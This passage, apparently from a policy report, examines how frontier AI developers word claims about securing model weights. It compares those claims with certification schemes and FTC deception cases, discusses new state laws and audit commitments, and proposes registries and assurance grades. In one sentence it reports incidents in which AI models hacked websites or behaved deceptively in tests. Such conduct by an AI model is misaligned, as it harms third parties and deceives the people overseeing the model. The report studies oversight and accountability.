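The lack of a publicly known theft of a leading model's weights is weak evidence that a developer has reached the security level it claims, because even a company that noticed a theft might not announce it. An estimate that cites the developers' published levels is not independent evidence either. If a newspaper then reports that "experts put the company at SL3", the company's own claim looks like an outside assessment.

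### Which wording inflates, and how

Each of the three certification schemes showed a different way to overstate or misread a label. Buyers took an EAL grade for a measure of strength, a validated module for a validated product, and "CMMC ready" or a self-score for a certification result. All three mistakes also appear in descriptions of weight security, but the first is reversed. A RAND level describes strength, and people are likely to assume that someone has checked the developer's security against it.

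| Wording | What a hurried reader may conclude | Closest parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Google: "generally aligned with RAND SL N" | Somebody has graded Google on RAND's scale | An EAL grade |
| Google: "Security Level 2+" | There is a recognised grade between SL2 and SL3 | The plus sign in "EAL4+" |
| Google: recommended level 3 or 4 | Google's models already have that protection | "CMMC ready" |
| Anthropic: "ASL-3" | The weights are safe from the same attackers as at SL3, wherever they are | A validated module taken for the product |
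| Anthropic: "broadly align" with SOC 2 and ISO standards | Outside auditors have approved the protection of the weights | "CMMC compliant" |
| xAI: security sufficient to stop non-state thieves | Somebody has tested it | A self-score of 110 |

Developers are more to blame for some of these misreadings than for others. Google warns against the first in its footnote, and Anthropic's list of excluded attackers corrects most of the fourth. xAI's wording is the most open to criticism, because its claim is strong enough to mislead even a reader who understands it correctly.

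A few statements avoid all three problems. Anthropic writes that sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers are out of scope, and that stopping them would take more than it has achieved. It names the attackers, does not present a goal as an achievement and does not rely on anyone else's authority. Google's disclaimer about RAND's benchmarks is similar. Both describe what the company does not claim, which is much easier to get right than describing what it does claim.

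The best positive claims are narrow ones about single controls. An assessor could test a claim such as "Privileged cloud identities require re-authentication hourly," which doesn't imply anything about the security of the whole company. Anthropic made ten such claims, and they would be the most informative statements any of these developers has published if readers knew which six had caveats.

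## Laws against false and misleading security claims

No certifier can withdraw a developer's claim to be at SL3. If the claim is false, government lawyers are best placed to act. The False Claims Act, which the Justice Department used against LOGZONE and MORSECORP, covers only requests for government money. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act is broader. It bans unfair or deceptive acts in commerce and applies to what a company tells any customer, including a business.

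### The deception test

Under the FTC (1983) policy statement on deception, a company's claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC does not have to show that anyone believed the claim or that the company meant to deceive.

Claims can be express or implied. The FTC decides what an advertisement implies by looking at the whole advertisement and sometimes at evidence of how people understood it. If reasonable people could read a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if it misleads only a significant minority. But sellers are not liable for every foolish reading. The FTC's example is that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

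Qualifications in small print may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people often read only the headline. A company could therefore mislead buyers by printing "EAL4+" in large type and leaving the scope to a document on another website. The FTC also considers the audience, and judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. By the same reasoning, "EAL4+" could be deceptive on a shop's home page but acceptable in a tender to a ministry whose staff read Security Targets.

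Obvious boasting is legal if ordinary buyers would not take it seriously. "The most trusted name in AI" would probably qualify, but a numbered security level would not, because it looks like a measurement. A 1984 Federal Trade Commission policy also requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so a developer can't announce a level and look for the evidence later.

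The FTC is slower to act on claims about cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, since a seller who lies about them loses repeat customers. That deterrent works less well for security claims, because a customer may never find out that the protection was weak.

### Henry Schein's "encryption"

Henry Schein Practice Solutions sells Dentrix, a program that dentists use to manage appointments, payments and patient records. In 2012 it released Dentrix G5, which it advertised as encrypting patient data. In its complaint, *In the Matter of Henry Schein Practice Solutions, Inc* (2016), the FTC alleged that the company had known since November 2010, when the database's supplier told it, that the protection was a proprietary algorithm that had never been publicly tested and was weaker than standard methods such as AES.

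The FTC charged the company with claiming industry-standard encryption, although none of the five marketing passages it quoted uses the term "industry-standard". They refer to "encryption capabilities" and an "encrypted format", and the FTC thought dentists would take this to mean industry-standard encryption. The second charge concerned HIPAA, the US law on health privacy. The brochure was hedged, promising only that encryption "plays a key role in your efforts to stay compliant", but an article in the company's magazine called the new database "an important line of defense" for dentists under strict legal duties. The FTC read the passages together as a claim that the software helped dentists to protect data as the law required, and alleged that it could not.

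The difference mattered because dentists do not have to notify patients about some breaches if they encrypted the data to a NIST standard. A dentist who believed the brochure could wrongly have decided not to notify patients after a theft.

In June 2013 the US government's computer emergency team described the protection as a "weak obfuscation algorithm", and the supplier agreed to rename it "Data Camouflage". Henry Schein kept advertising encryption for another seven months. It then switched to "a data masking technique using cryptographic technology", which was more accurate, but most dentists would probably have learned very little from it.

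Henry Schein agreed to pay $250,000 (FTC, 2016). The order also prohibits the company from misleading customers about whether its products use industry-standard encryption, and required it to notify everyone who bought Dentrix G5 while it was making the claims. The FTC normally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act, but such orders last 20 years, and at the time each violation of one could bring a fine of up to $16,000.

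Because the company settled, no court ruled on the FTC's reading of "encryption". If that reading is right, "FIPS compliant" could also be deceptive, because a hospital could reasonably take it to mean that a laboratory had tested the encryption. In its defence, a vendor could cite NIST's definition, under which the phrase means only that the vendor believes the product meets the standard. That defence would be stronger if the buyer were a federal agency that knows NIST's vocabulary than if it were a hospital.

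### TRUSTe's missing reviews

Edelman had shown that websites with a TRUSTe seal were more likely than others to be untrustworthy, but the FTC's case against TRUSTe rested on missed reviews, which were easier to prove. TRUSTe's published rules required every company with a seal to be recertified each year. According to the complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc.* (2015), TRUSTe skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe responded that this was less than 10% of the reviews it did in those years, the law firm Winston & Strawn reported. The missed reviews cannot explain Edelman's result, because his data come from January 2006.

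The FTC's other charge was that TRUSTe had given its clients the means to deceive. TRUSTe was a non-profit until July 2008 and required its clients to say so in their privacy policies. When it became a for-profit company, it told its clients but kept certifying some who had not changed the text, and a few were still calling it a non-profit in the autumn of 2013. The same legal theory could apply to a consultant who supplies customers with the words "CMMC compliant" for their own brochures, or to a data-centre operator who supplies AI developers with the phrase "SL5-ready".

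TRUSTe neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Under the FTC's order, it paid $200,000 and may not misrepresent how it evaluates companies, how often it does so, or its own independence. The order runs until at least March 2035. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reported that, according to the FTC, seals persuade consumers and so need to be truthful.

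Edelman had complained that the seal was a bad guide to which websites to trust, but the FTC did not allege this. If TRUSTe had promised reviews "from time to time" and done them as often as it actually did, the first charge would have failed. Deception law holds companies to what they promise, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Anthropic promised less, for whatever reason, when it narrowed its definition of ASL-3 in May 2025.

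### Lapsed and unfinished memberships

The FTC's longest run of cases about false membership claims involved two schemes for moving personal data from Europe to the United States. Companies joined the Safe Harbor, and later its replacement, the Privacy Shield, by certifying to the US Department of Commerce that they followed certain privacy rules. The Benton Institute's *Three Companies Agree to Settle FTC Charges* reports that the FTC brought 39 cases under the Safe Harbor and describes the first three under the Privacy Shield.

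Four of the companies, including the software company LotaData, had applied but never completed the steps for certification, yet their websites said that they were certified, the FTC alleged. The FTC (2020) also settled with two companies that had let their membership expire, Global Data Vault and TDARX, and with two more that it accused of falsely claiming to take part. In an earlier batch of cases, twelve businesses, among them internet providers and National Football League teams, settled charges that they had falsely claimed current certification, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Targets Multiple Industries in International Safe Harbor Enforcement Actions*. The FTC also sent warning letters to 13 companies that claimed membership of the Safe Harbor after it had ceased to exist, the legal news site JD Supra reported.

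According to Alston & Bird, the first three Privacy Shield settlements involved no reported fine, only duties such as record-keeping and reports to the FTC. But the cases were easy to bring, because a company's claim could be checked against the Commerce Department's list of participants. The same method would work against a vendor that calls a module "validated" while it is still in NIST's queue, or a contractor that claims a C3PAO's certificate it does not have. It would not work against a developer that claims SL3, because there is no list of developers that have reached it.

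Companies certified themselves, so a company that had filed its papers could truthfully claim membership even if no one had checked how it handled data. In these cases, the FTC was often acting against companies that falsely claimed to have completed a self-attestation.

### Two rules from environmental marketing

"Eco-friendly" has much the same problem as "secure", but regulators have addressed it in more detail. The FTC's Green Guides explain how the agency applies the deception test to environmental claims. The Guides are not legally binding, so the FTC still has to prove deception in each case.

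The 2012 edition of the FTC's Green Guides warns that an environmental seal that doesn't convey its basis probably suggests a general environmental benefit. Sellers can almost never prove so broad a claim, so they should state clearly and prominently, next to the seal, which specific benefits it covers. A seller needs evidence for everything the seal implies, even if someone else issued the certificate. In one of the FTC's examples, a paint manufacturer puts a "GreenLogo" seal on its own paint. Customers would assume that an independent expert had awarded it, so the manufacturer has to disclose that it awarded the seal to itself, and for what. The seller also has to make clear whether a claim applies to the whole product, a part of it or the packaging.

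EU Directive 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, goes further. It adds several practices to the list of those that EU law always treats as unfair to consumers, so that an authority need not show that a particular claim misled anybody. Three of the additions are close to the problems with security labels:

- a generic claim such as "environmentally friendly", unless the seller can show recognised excellent performance or specifies the claim clearly on the same medium
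- a claim about a whole product or business that is true only of a part, such as "made with recycled material" when only the packaging is recycled
- a sustainability label that neither a public authority nor a certification scheme with independent monitoring stands behind

The directive also treats a promise about future environmental performance as misleading unless the trader has published a detailed plan with measurable targets and has an independent expert check progress regularly.

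Neither rule covers security, and the directive protects only consumers, while most buyers of firewalls and many buyers of AI services are businesses. But the reasoning behind both rules applies easily to security claims. A label with no stated basis suggests that a product is secure in general, just as a green leaf suggests that it is good for the environment in general. If the whole-product rule had applied to security in 2010, Kingston and SanDisk could not have presented a drive as certified because the chip inside it was. The rule on future performance, if extended to security, would cover a developer's claim to be "on track for SL4".

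The ban on labels without a certifier would work badly for AI weight security for now, because a developer could not display "SL3" at all, however good its evidence. The ban would also allow BSI's consumer security label, because a public authority set it up, even though some German shoppers mistook the manufacturer's assurance on it for BSI's own finding. The Green Guides' approach would suit a label like SL3 better, since a developer could use the label if it disclosed that it had awarded the level to itself and on what basis.

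Some EU rules apply to claims about any subject. Long before 2024, the same list of unfair practices included displaying a quality mark without authorisation and falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product. A developer that falsely told European consumers that RAND had approved its security would break the second of these rules today.

### California and New York

California was the first of the two states to write a rule for AI developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk that its models pose or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million,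 also may not make such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework", the safety policy that the law requires it to publish. Neither ban applies to a statement "made in good faith and … reasonable under the circumstances".

Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. The definition explicitly includes risks from how a developer stores a model. The published policy must also describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. A claim about weight security is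 therefore very likely a statement about managing catastrophic risk, and if the policy names a security level, it may also be a statement about compliance with the policy.

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million and added the exception for good faith, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

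The first ban applies to every frontier developer, but the penalty clause covers only large ones. A smaller developer that lies about the security of its weights breaks the law but faces no stated penalty, although the FTC could still pursue it.

New York copied California's wording when legislators replaced the original text of its 2025 RAISE Act through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The bans and the good-faith exception, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), match California's almost word for word and take effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike California, New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", and a more detailed policy gives the attorney general more statements to check.

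New York's penalties are also higher for repeat offenders, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). The attorney general enforces the act, which gives customers no right to sue. Developers that leave false information in their registration face a separate penalty of $1,000 a day, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The registration covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, so this penalty will rarely affect a claim about security.

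Both states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or their own cybersecurity. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full text for five years. If Anthropic's August risk report falls under these rules, an attorney general, unlike the public, could in principle compare the six redacted caveats with the public claims about the same controls.

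### The FTC's subpoenas

*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September 2026 that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency had begun the inquiry that summer, and a spokesperson confirmed in mid-October that it had issued subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

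The FTC sent the demands on 14 October, and each ran to more than 50 pages, according to a person familiar with them cited by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The agency wanted marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and it planned to make senior executives testify. On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

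The inquiry followed incidents in which the companies' models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, and nothing in the reporting indicates that it concerns theft of weights. The FTC has not accused either company of deception. But it asked for both marketing materials and incident records, so it can compare what the companies told customers with what they knew, which is how it built its case against Henry Schein. It could use the same comparison to expose an inflated claim about weight security.

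### Testing "aligned with SL3"

Suppose a large developer writes on its website, "The security of our model weights is aligned with SL3." No regulator or court appears to have ruled on a phrase like this. Google uses similar wording, but it says "generally aligned" to explain the levels it recommends, which is a weaker claim than one about its own defences. The outcome of a legal case would depend on facts that readers of the website do not have.

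| Facts behind the claim | Under the FTC's test | Under SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher with access could copy the weights alone, and the developer knows | Probably deceptive, since the SL3 goal includes insiders | Probably misleading, with a weak good-faith defence |
| The main controls are planned for next year | False, since the sentence is in the present tense | False, and hard to excuse |
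| The claim is true of the master copy but not of copies on a partner's machines | Probably deceptive | Misleading if the developer knew or should have checked |
| Careful staff judged that the defences meet the goal, without completing RAND's list | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Criminals steal the weights two years after a careful assessment | Not proof that the claim was false | Good-faith exception likely to apply |

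The word "aligned" gives a developer less legal protection than it seems to. The FTC's complaint against Henry Schein cited a brochure with hedged wording, although it also cited bolder advertisements. A corporate customer would reasonably take "aligned with SL3" to mean protection about as good as SL3. If the developer knows of a large gap, such as the missing protection against insiders, the word "aligned" does not remove the false impression. A footnote disclosing the gap might not remove it either, if most readers see only the main claim.

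The phrase is merely vague where the shortfall is small or depends on which version of SL3 the reader has in mind. RAND gives no threshold for "aligned", and a developer can meet its goal for SL3 without implementing every measure it lists, or the reverse. A developer that has every important defence but no honeypots has probably not deceived anybody. To show otherwise, the FTC might need evidence of what buyers think the phrase means, such as a survey. Whether the phrase is deceptive could also depend on its audience. Security specialists know that RAND does not certify developers, while a journalist or a small business may assume that somebody has graded the developer. It is unclear whether the FTC would consider that assumption reasonable.

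Materiality may be hard to prove because the theft of a model's weights mostly endangers the public and the developer's profits. A customer who uses the model through the developer's website may lose nothing, so a lawyer could argue that the security claim does not affect what customers buy. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, which helps with the words "SL3" but less with anything they imply. SB 53 avoids much of this difficulty because it addresses catastrophic risk, but it doesn't define "material" or "misleading", and courts may or may not adopt the FTC's meanings.

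The good-faith exception in both states covers a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable. A chief executive who sincerely believes that the company is at SL3 because of a slide would be acting in good faith, but the belief would hardly be reasonable if nobody had compared the company's controls with RAND's goal. LOGZONE could have believed in its score of 110 in the same way. A reasonable claim would rest on something like a written comparison with the SL3 goal, a list of the systems that hold weights, and a test attack by capable outsiders, after which the developer fixed the problems they found. The developer could then be wrong about its attackers without having broken either state's law. Federal deception law has no such exception, although a careful assessment would also supply the reasonable basis that the FTC requires.

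A developer can also lose the protection of good faith when it learns that its claim is wrong, for example because an outside team has reached the weights through an unguarded research server. MORSECORP was in that position after its consultant reported a score of −142, as was Henry Schein after the government published its warning. SB 53 prohibits making a misleading statement but doesn't mention leaving an old one online, so a developer might argue that it made the statement only once, when it was still reasonable. That argument would fail if the developer then repeated the claim to a customer.

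## Rules that would keep weight-security claims accurate

To cite a RAND level safely, a developer needs a claim that readers cannot reasonably misinterpret. There seems to be no standard format for such a claim, which would mostly state the facts that labels like "EAL4+" and "CMMC ready" leave out.

### Building the claim

A developer that claims "Our model weights are at SL3" should name the edition of the scale, because RAND's 2026 extension renamed the levels. It should also state whether it means the goal, which an assessor can partly test by attacking the system, or the benchmark, which an assessor can check item by item.

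The claim also has to identify the weights and environments it covers, which a developer can easily get wrong in good faith. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading developers, uses the term "abstraction error" for treating a correct finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. In one of its examples, a company's public interface is well guarded, but its weight storage or internal code repositories are much easier to break into. The paper also mentions the risk from custom weights that a company has moved to a customer's data centre. A claim should therefore cover every full copy of the model's weights, including those on cloud partners' machines, or list the copies it leaves out.

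Readers can't tell from a security level alone which attackers a developer has excluded. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry once AI can automate the work of top research teams. The requirement would be set by the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, so developers inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Two developers could therefore both be roughly in line with SL4 but have prepared for different attackers.

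The claim should say who did the assessment, who paid for it, and whether the assessor helped design the controls. It should describe the method in enough detail for a reader to tell two weeks of reading documents from months of test attacks. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list what they did not examine and why. A customer should worry much more if the company refused access than if the auditors ran out of time.

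Finally, the claim needs the date of the assessment, an expiry date and a list of events that would void it.

### One weak environment out of four

A hypothetical developer keeps full copies of its strongest model in a training cluster, a research cluster, the servers its own staff use and the servers behind its public service. Outside assessors find that the research cluster meets only the SL2 goal, because 300 researchers can copy the weights there without anyone else's approval. The other three environments meet the SL3 goal.

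The press office could write that the company's weight security is "aligned with SL3". Three of the four environments support that, and so does the average level, 2.75, if someone rounds it up. The full statement would be something like this:

> All four environments that hold a full copy of Model A's weights meet RAND's SL2 security goal (2024 definitions), and three also meet the SL3 goal. We have not completed RAND's benchmarks. We do not claim that any of the four is protected against state agencies, or that the one that meets only SL2 is protected against organised criminals or our own staff. We paid an outside firm, which had no part in designing our controls, to assess all four from June to September 2026 through interviews, samples of access logs and test attacks. This claim expires on 30 September 2027. We will suspend it if we add an environment, weaken a control or find unauthorised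 access to the weights.

A customer who reads only "aligned with SL3" can't know that a weaker environment exists. The full statement lets the customer see that a criminal group would have one comparatively easy way in, and when to ask for a new assessment. The press office will probably dislike the full statement because it lowers the headline number from 3 to 2.

The case for reporting the weakest environment is that a thief needs only one copy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a criminal group has a 5% chance of stealing the weights from an environment at SL3 and a 40% chance from one at SL2. A group that knows where the weak environment is will attack it and succeed 40% of the time. If the group tries all four independently, its chance of at least one success is

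1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60) ≈ 49%

Raising the research cluster to SL3 would cut this to about 19%. Making the other three environments impossible to break into would cut it only to 40%. Real attempts would not be independent, because an intruder in one cluster may find passwords for another, but that makes the weak environment more important.

Reporting only the weakest environment's level can understate how well a company protects its best model, for example if the research cluster is at SL2 but holds only an old model or fragments from which nobody could rebuild the weights. The developer should therefore apply the rule to each model separately and count only full copies. This would also give it a reason to delete copies, since removing the weights from the research cluster might be the easiest way to raise the reported level.

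An environment that nobody has assessed should count as the weakest. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Under this rule, if a cloud partner refused to admit assessors, the developer could not report a security level for any model it sells through that partner.

### Controls on the wording

A good claim tends to lose its qualifications as people repeat it, so someone has to control the short version too. One way is to reserve a word for each kind of check:

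- "working towards" for plans
- "self-assessed" for the developer's own judgment
- "independently assessed" for the judgment of an outside firm
- "certified" for the decision of an accredited body that can also withdraw it

Reserving specific words for each kind of assessment would stop a developer from presenting its own opinion as an outside finding. CMMC already does this for defence contractors by labelling assessments "(Self)" or "(C3PAO)", the latter meaning an outside assessor. The reserved words should keep their ordinary meanings, because few buyers could have known that British officials distinguished between "evaluated" and "certified" card terminals. NIST's rules leave "compliant" uncontrolled, so vendors may apply it to a product simply because they believe it meets the standard. Developers should stop using "aligned" unless it is defined as strictly as the Defense Department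 defines "equivalent".

A public registry would make false and lapsed claims easy to catch. Because the Commerce Department kept a list of Privacy Shield members, the FTC could pursue companies that falsely claimed to be on it. Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker, run by an oversight body, with each developer's policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. For weight security, each entry could hold the full statement, so that a journalist who saw only "SL2" could look up the rest. The assessor should write the entry. Vendors write the descriptions on NIST's list, which is how Kingston's promise about its USB drives ended up there. The public should also be able to read the entries, unlike those in the Defense Department's supplier database.

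Security levels should expire, probably after a year at most, so that developers can't rely on old assessments. BSI gave Check Point's certificate five years, which is too long for weights when attackers' tools are improving quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing matters, such as a company's general security, once or twice a year, with extra reviews after events such as a new model or a serious incident.

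Some events should affect a claim before it expires, including a new cloud partner, wider staff access, the removal of a control, a much more capable model in the same storage, and a break-in. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a new Illinois law counts unauthorised access to or modification of model weights as a "critical safety incident". A registry could use the same definition to decide when to suspend a claim.

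If even small changes void a security claim, developers will avoid making useful ones. Under FIPS 140, a vendor that fixes a flaw loses the validation for the fixed version, and AI developers change their systems constantly. It would be better to mark a claim "under review" after a change and void it only if the assessor finds that the security level has dropped. Brundage and colleagues make a similar proposal but concede that the field has not agreed on how big a change should trigger a new review.

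A rule that voids claims after a break-in also penalises developers that look hard for break-ins. Protected channels for employees who report concerns would help, and so would auditors with access to the logs. But a developer that doesn't look would still have an advantage over an equally insecure one that does.

### Grades of assurance

The short version of a claim should also convey how carefully someone checked it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the leading developers:

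| Grade | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks, mostly through its programming interface, and read some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months on internal documents, samples of logs and interviews with several teams | Problems in systems they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
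| AAL-3, high | Keep continuous access for several years, with authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Verify continuously, with several teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are loose. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-1 was already achievable, that AAL-2 would become achievable by the middle of the year, and that the two higher grades might follow in 2027 with heavy investment. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

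The grades cover all of a developer's safety and security practices, not only its protection against model theft. At AAL-1, auditors test a model mostly through its programming interface and learn very little about who can copy its weights, so a security level checked this way would depend mainly on the developer's own claims. At AAL-2, auditors can find basic failures of security controls and compare written policy with practice. They still have to assume that the systems they sampled are typical, and if they had left out the research cluster in the example, they could have reported SL3. Only at AAL-3 would auditors directly verify every important part of the developer's security.

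The assurance grade should therefore rise with the security level a developer claims. A company that claims to stop criminals might reasonably offer moderate assurance. A company that claims SL4 should offer more, because state attackers look for the systems that a sample would miss. A registry could refuse to list SL4 claims with less than high assurance, although it would probably have none to list for now.

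Printing the two numbers together would be a mistake, because a reader who sees "SL3, AAL-2" could easily mix up the scales. AAL also already stands for Authenticator Assurance Level, a grade for login methods, as Brundage and colleagues discovered after finishing most of their paper. Logins are part of weight security, so a specialist could read "AAL-2" as a login grade. "SL2, moderate assurance, September 2026" avoids both problems and is still short enough for a brochure.

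The grades also come with rules about auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and would not let payment depend on the result. They also want standard contract terms so that developers can't shop for a lenient firm, a problem Murdoch and colleagues found among security laboratories. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but that limit would be hard to meet in a field with so few clients. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the developer to pay for the audit.

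### Who could own the terms

RAND wrote the scale but runs no scheme, so reserved words and a registry would need an owner. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND report, studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They then sketched three regimes for AI developers:

| | Government-enforced standards | Authorisation for federal use | Industry-led certification |
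|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | A new institute in the Commerce Department, created by Congress | An extension of FedRAMP | A consortium |
| Developers covered | All that make high-risk models | Those that sell to the federal government | Volunteers |
| Checks | Audits, inspections and government test attacks | Outside assessor | Outside assessor, then a committee |
| Main sanctions | Penalties, suspension of operations, public disclosure | Loss of authorisation | Loss of certification, public disclosure |
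| Security achieved | High | Medium | Medium-low |
| Likely compliance | High | Medium | Medium-low |
| Burden on industry | Heavy | Medium | Light |

Their fourth option was self-regulation with some government help, which is close to the present arrangement for RAND levels. They rated it low for both security and compliance.

These ratings cover how secure developers would become, not how accurate their claims would be. A scheme with a modest standard can still make companies describe themselves correctly. The consortium looks better on accuracy. Its design already includes a public registry and decertification, and it needs no act of Congress. However, any developer could stay out and keep writing "aligned with SL3".

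The consortium could prevent this if it owned its terms as certification marks, as NIST owns the FIPS logos. It may be too late for "SL3", which people have used freely since 2024, so the consortium might need a new name. Developers would also write the rules for their own claims. Mitch and colleagues expect lenient standards, because strict ones could discourage developers from joining a voluntary scheme, but they think developers may take rules more seriously if they helped write them.

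Federal authorisation would build on an existing scheme with experienced assessors, but it would add new tier labels of High, Medium and Low. Readers could confuse its "High" with OpenAI's. Developers would also advertise the authorisation to customers outside government, as vendors do with FIPS validation.

Only the government-enforced regime would cover developers that don't want to take part. Mitch and colleagues think it has the best chance of getting developers to defend against states, but it would cost the industry the most.

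If the only goal is accurate claims, the most practical arrangement for now is probably a consortium that owns the terms, with public authorities acting against companies that misuse them. The FTC can already do this under deception law, and California's attorney general can under SB 53. Either would have a much easier case against a developer that falsely claimed to be on the registry than against one that called itself "aligned".

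### Audits now due

No current or scheduled U.S. audit requirement appears to include verifying a RAND security level, although some may partly address weight security.

The nearest deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI), which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed on 29 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that the White House had announced no way of enforcing the commitments, which President Trump called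 "morally binding".

The auditors will mainly examine model safety rather than weight security. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the White House described their job as "to monitor model safety". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the controls they are to assess. These monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to keep models from hacking into other systems. The summary does not mention theft of weights. A company could add weight security to its auditor's contract, but the Accord doesn't seem to require it.

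From January, each of the six companies could truthfully advertise that it has an independent auditor, even if the auditor has not started work. Vendors on NIST's list of modules in testing can make a similar claim before anyone has decided whether their modules pass.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the Accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Two developers could fulfil the same commitment with audits of very different rigour, and customers could mistake a narrow finding for a general endorsement. Desai runs an audit firm that would benefit from stricter rules on who may audit, but the objection is sound. The same problem arose in Britain, where APACS accepted a card terminal after an "evaluation" by a laboratory it would not name.

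Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first US state law to require outside audits of AI developers, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the threshold at $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, according to Wilson Sonsini. Auditors must be independent, have suitable experience and get access to all the materials they need (DLA Piper, 2026), which addresses part of Desai's objection.

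The auditors will check whether each developer follows its own published safety framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists what the framework must cover, including how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. If a framework commits the developer to the SL3 goal for those weights, an auditor would presumably have to judge whether their protection meets it. This is the closest any of the new duties comes to checking a stated security level.

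However, the developer writes the framework. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says the audits confirm compliance with companies' "own standards". A developer could describe its practices without mentioning a level, leaving the auditor no level to check. Or it could follow Google, whose framework accepts security below the recommended level if the company "otherwise" judges it adequate. An auditor could correctly find that such a developer had complied with its framework, and the developer's marketing staff could advertise this as "independently audited, SL3". The prospect of an audit might lead developers to remove levels from their frameworks.

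The audit may cover more than the framework's wording. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, describes auditors whose summaries are public and who also assess whether internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. An auditor with that task could report that a developer has no evidence for the security level it claims. According to the NYU centre, New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement in the RAISE Act and later removed it.

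Other legislators are considering who should audit developers. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", that would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Licensing would make "independently assessed" mean more, though it wouldn't add weight-security levels to what auditors check.

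Developers' own commitments are looser. Anthropic says in its policy that it aims to have independent outsiders review its Risk Reports. For models that can automate AI research, it plans a review by at least one party that is "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested". The August report included Anthropic's account of its weight security, so an outside reviewer of a similar report could judge whether the evidence supports ASL-3 and whether the caveats Anthropic redacted matter. The reviewer would have no RAND level to check, because Anthropic does not claim one. Google promises outside experts only "as needed".

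### Objections

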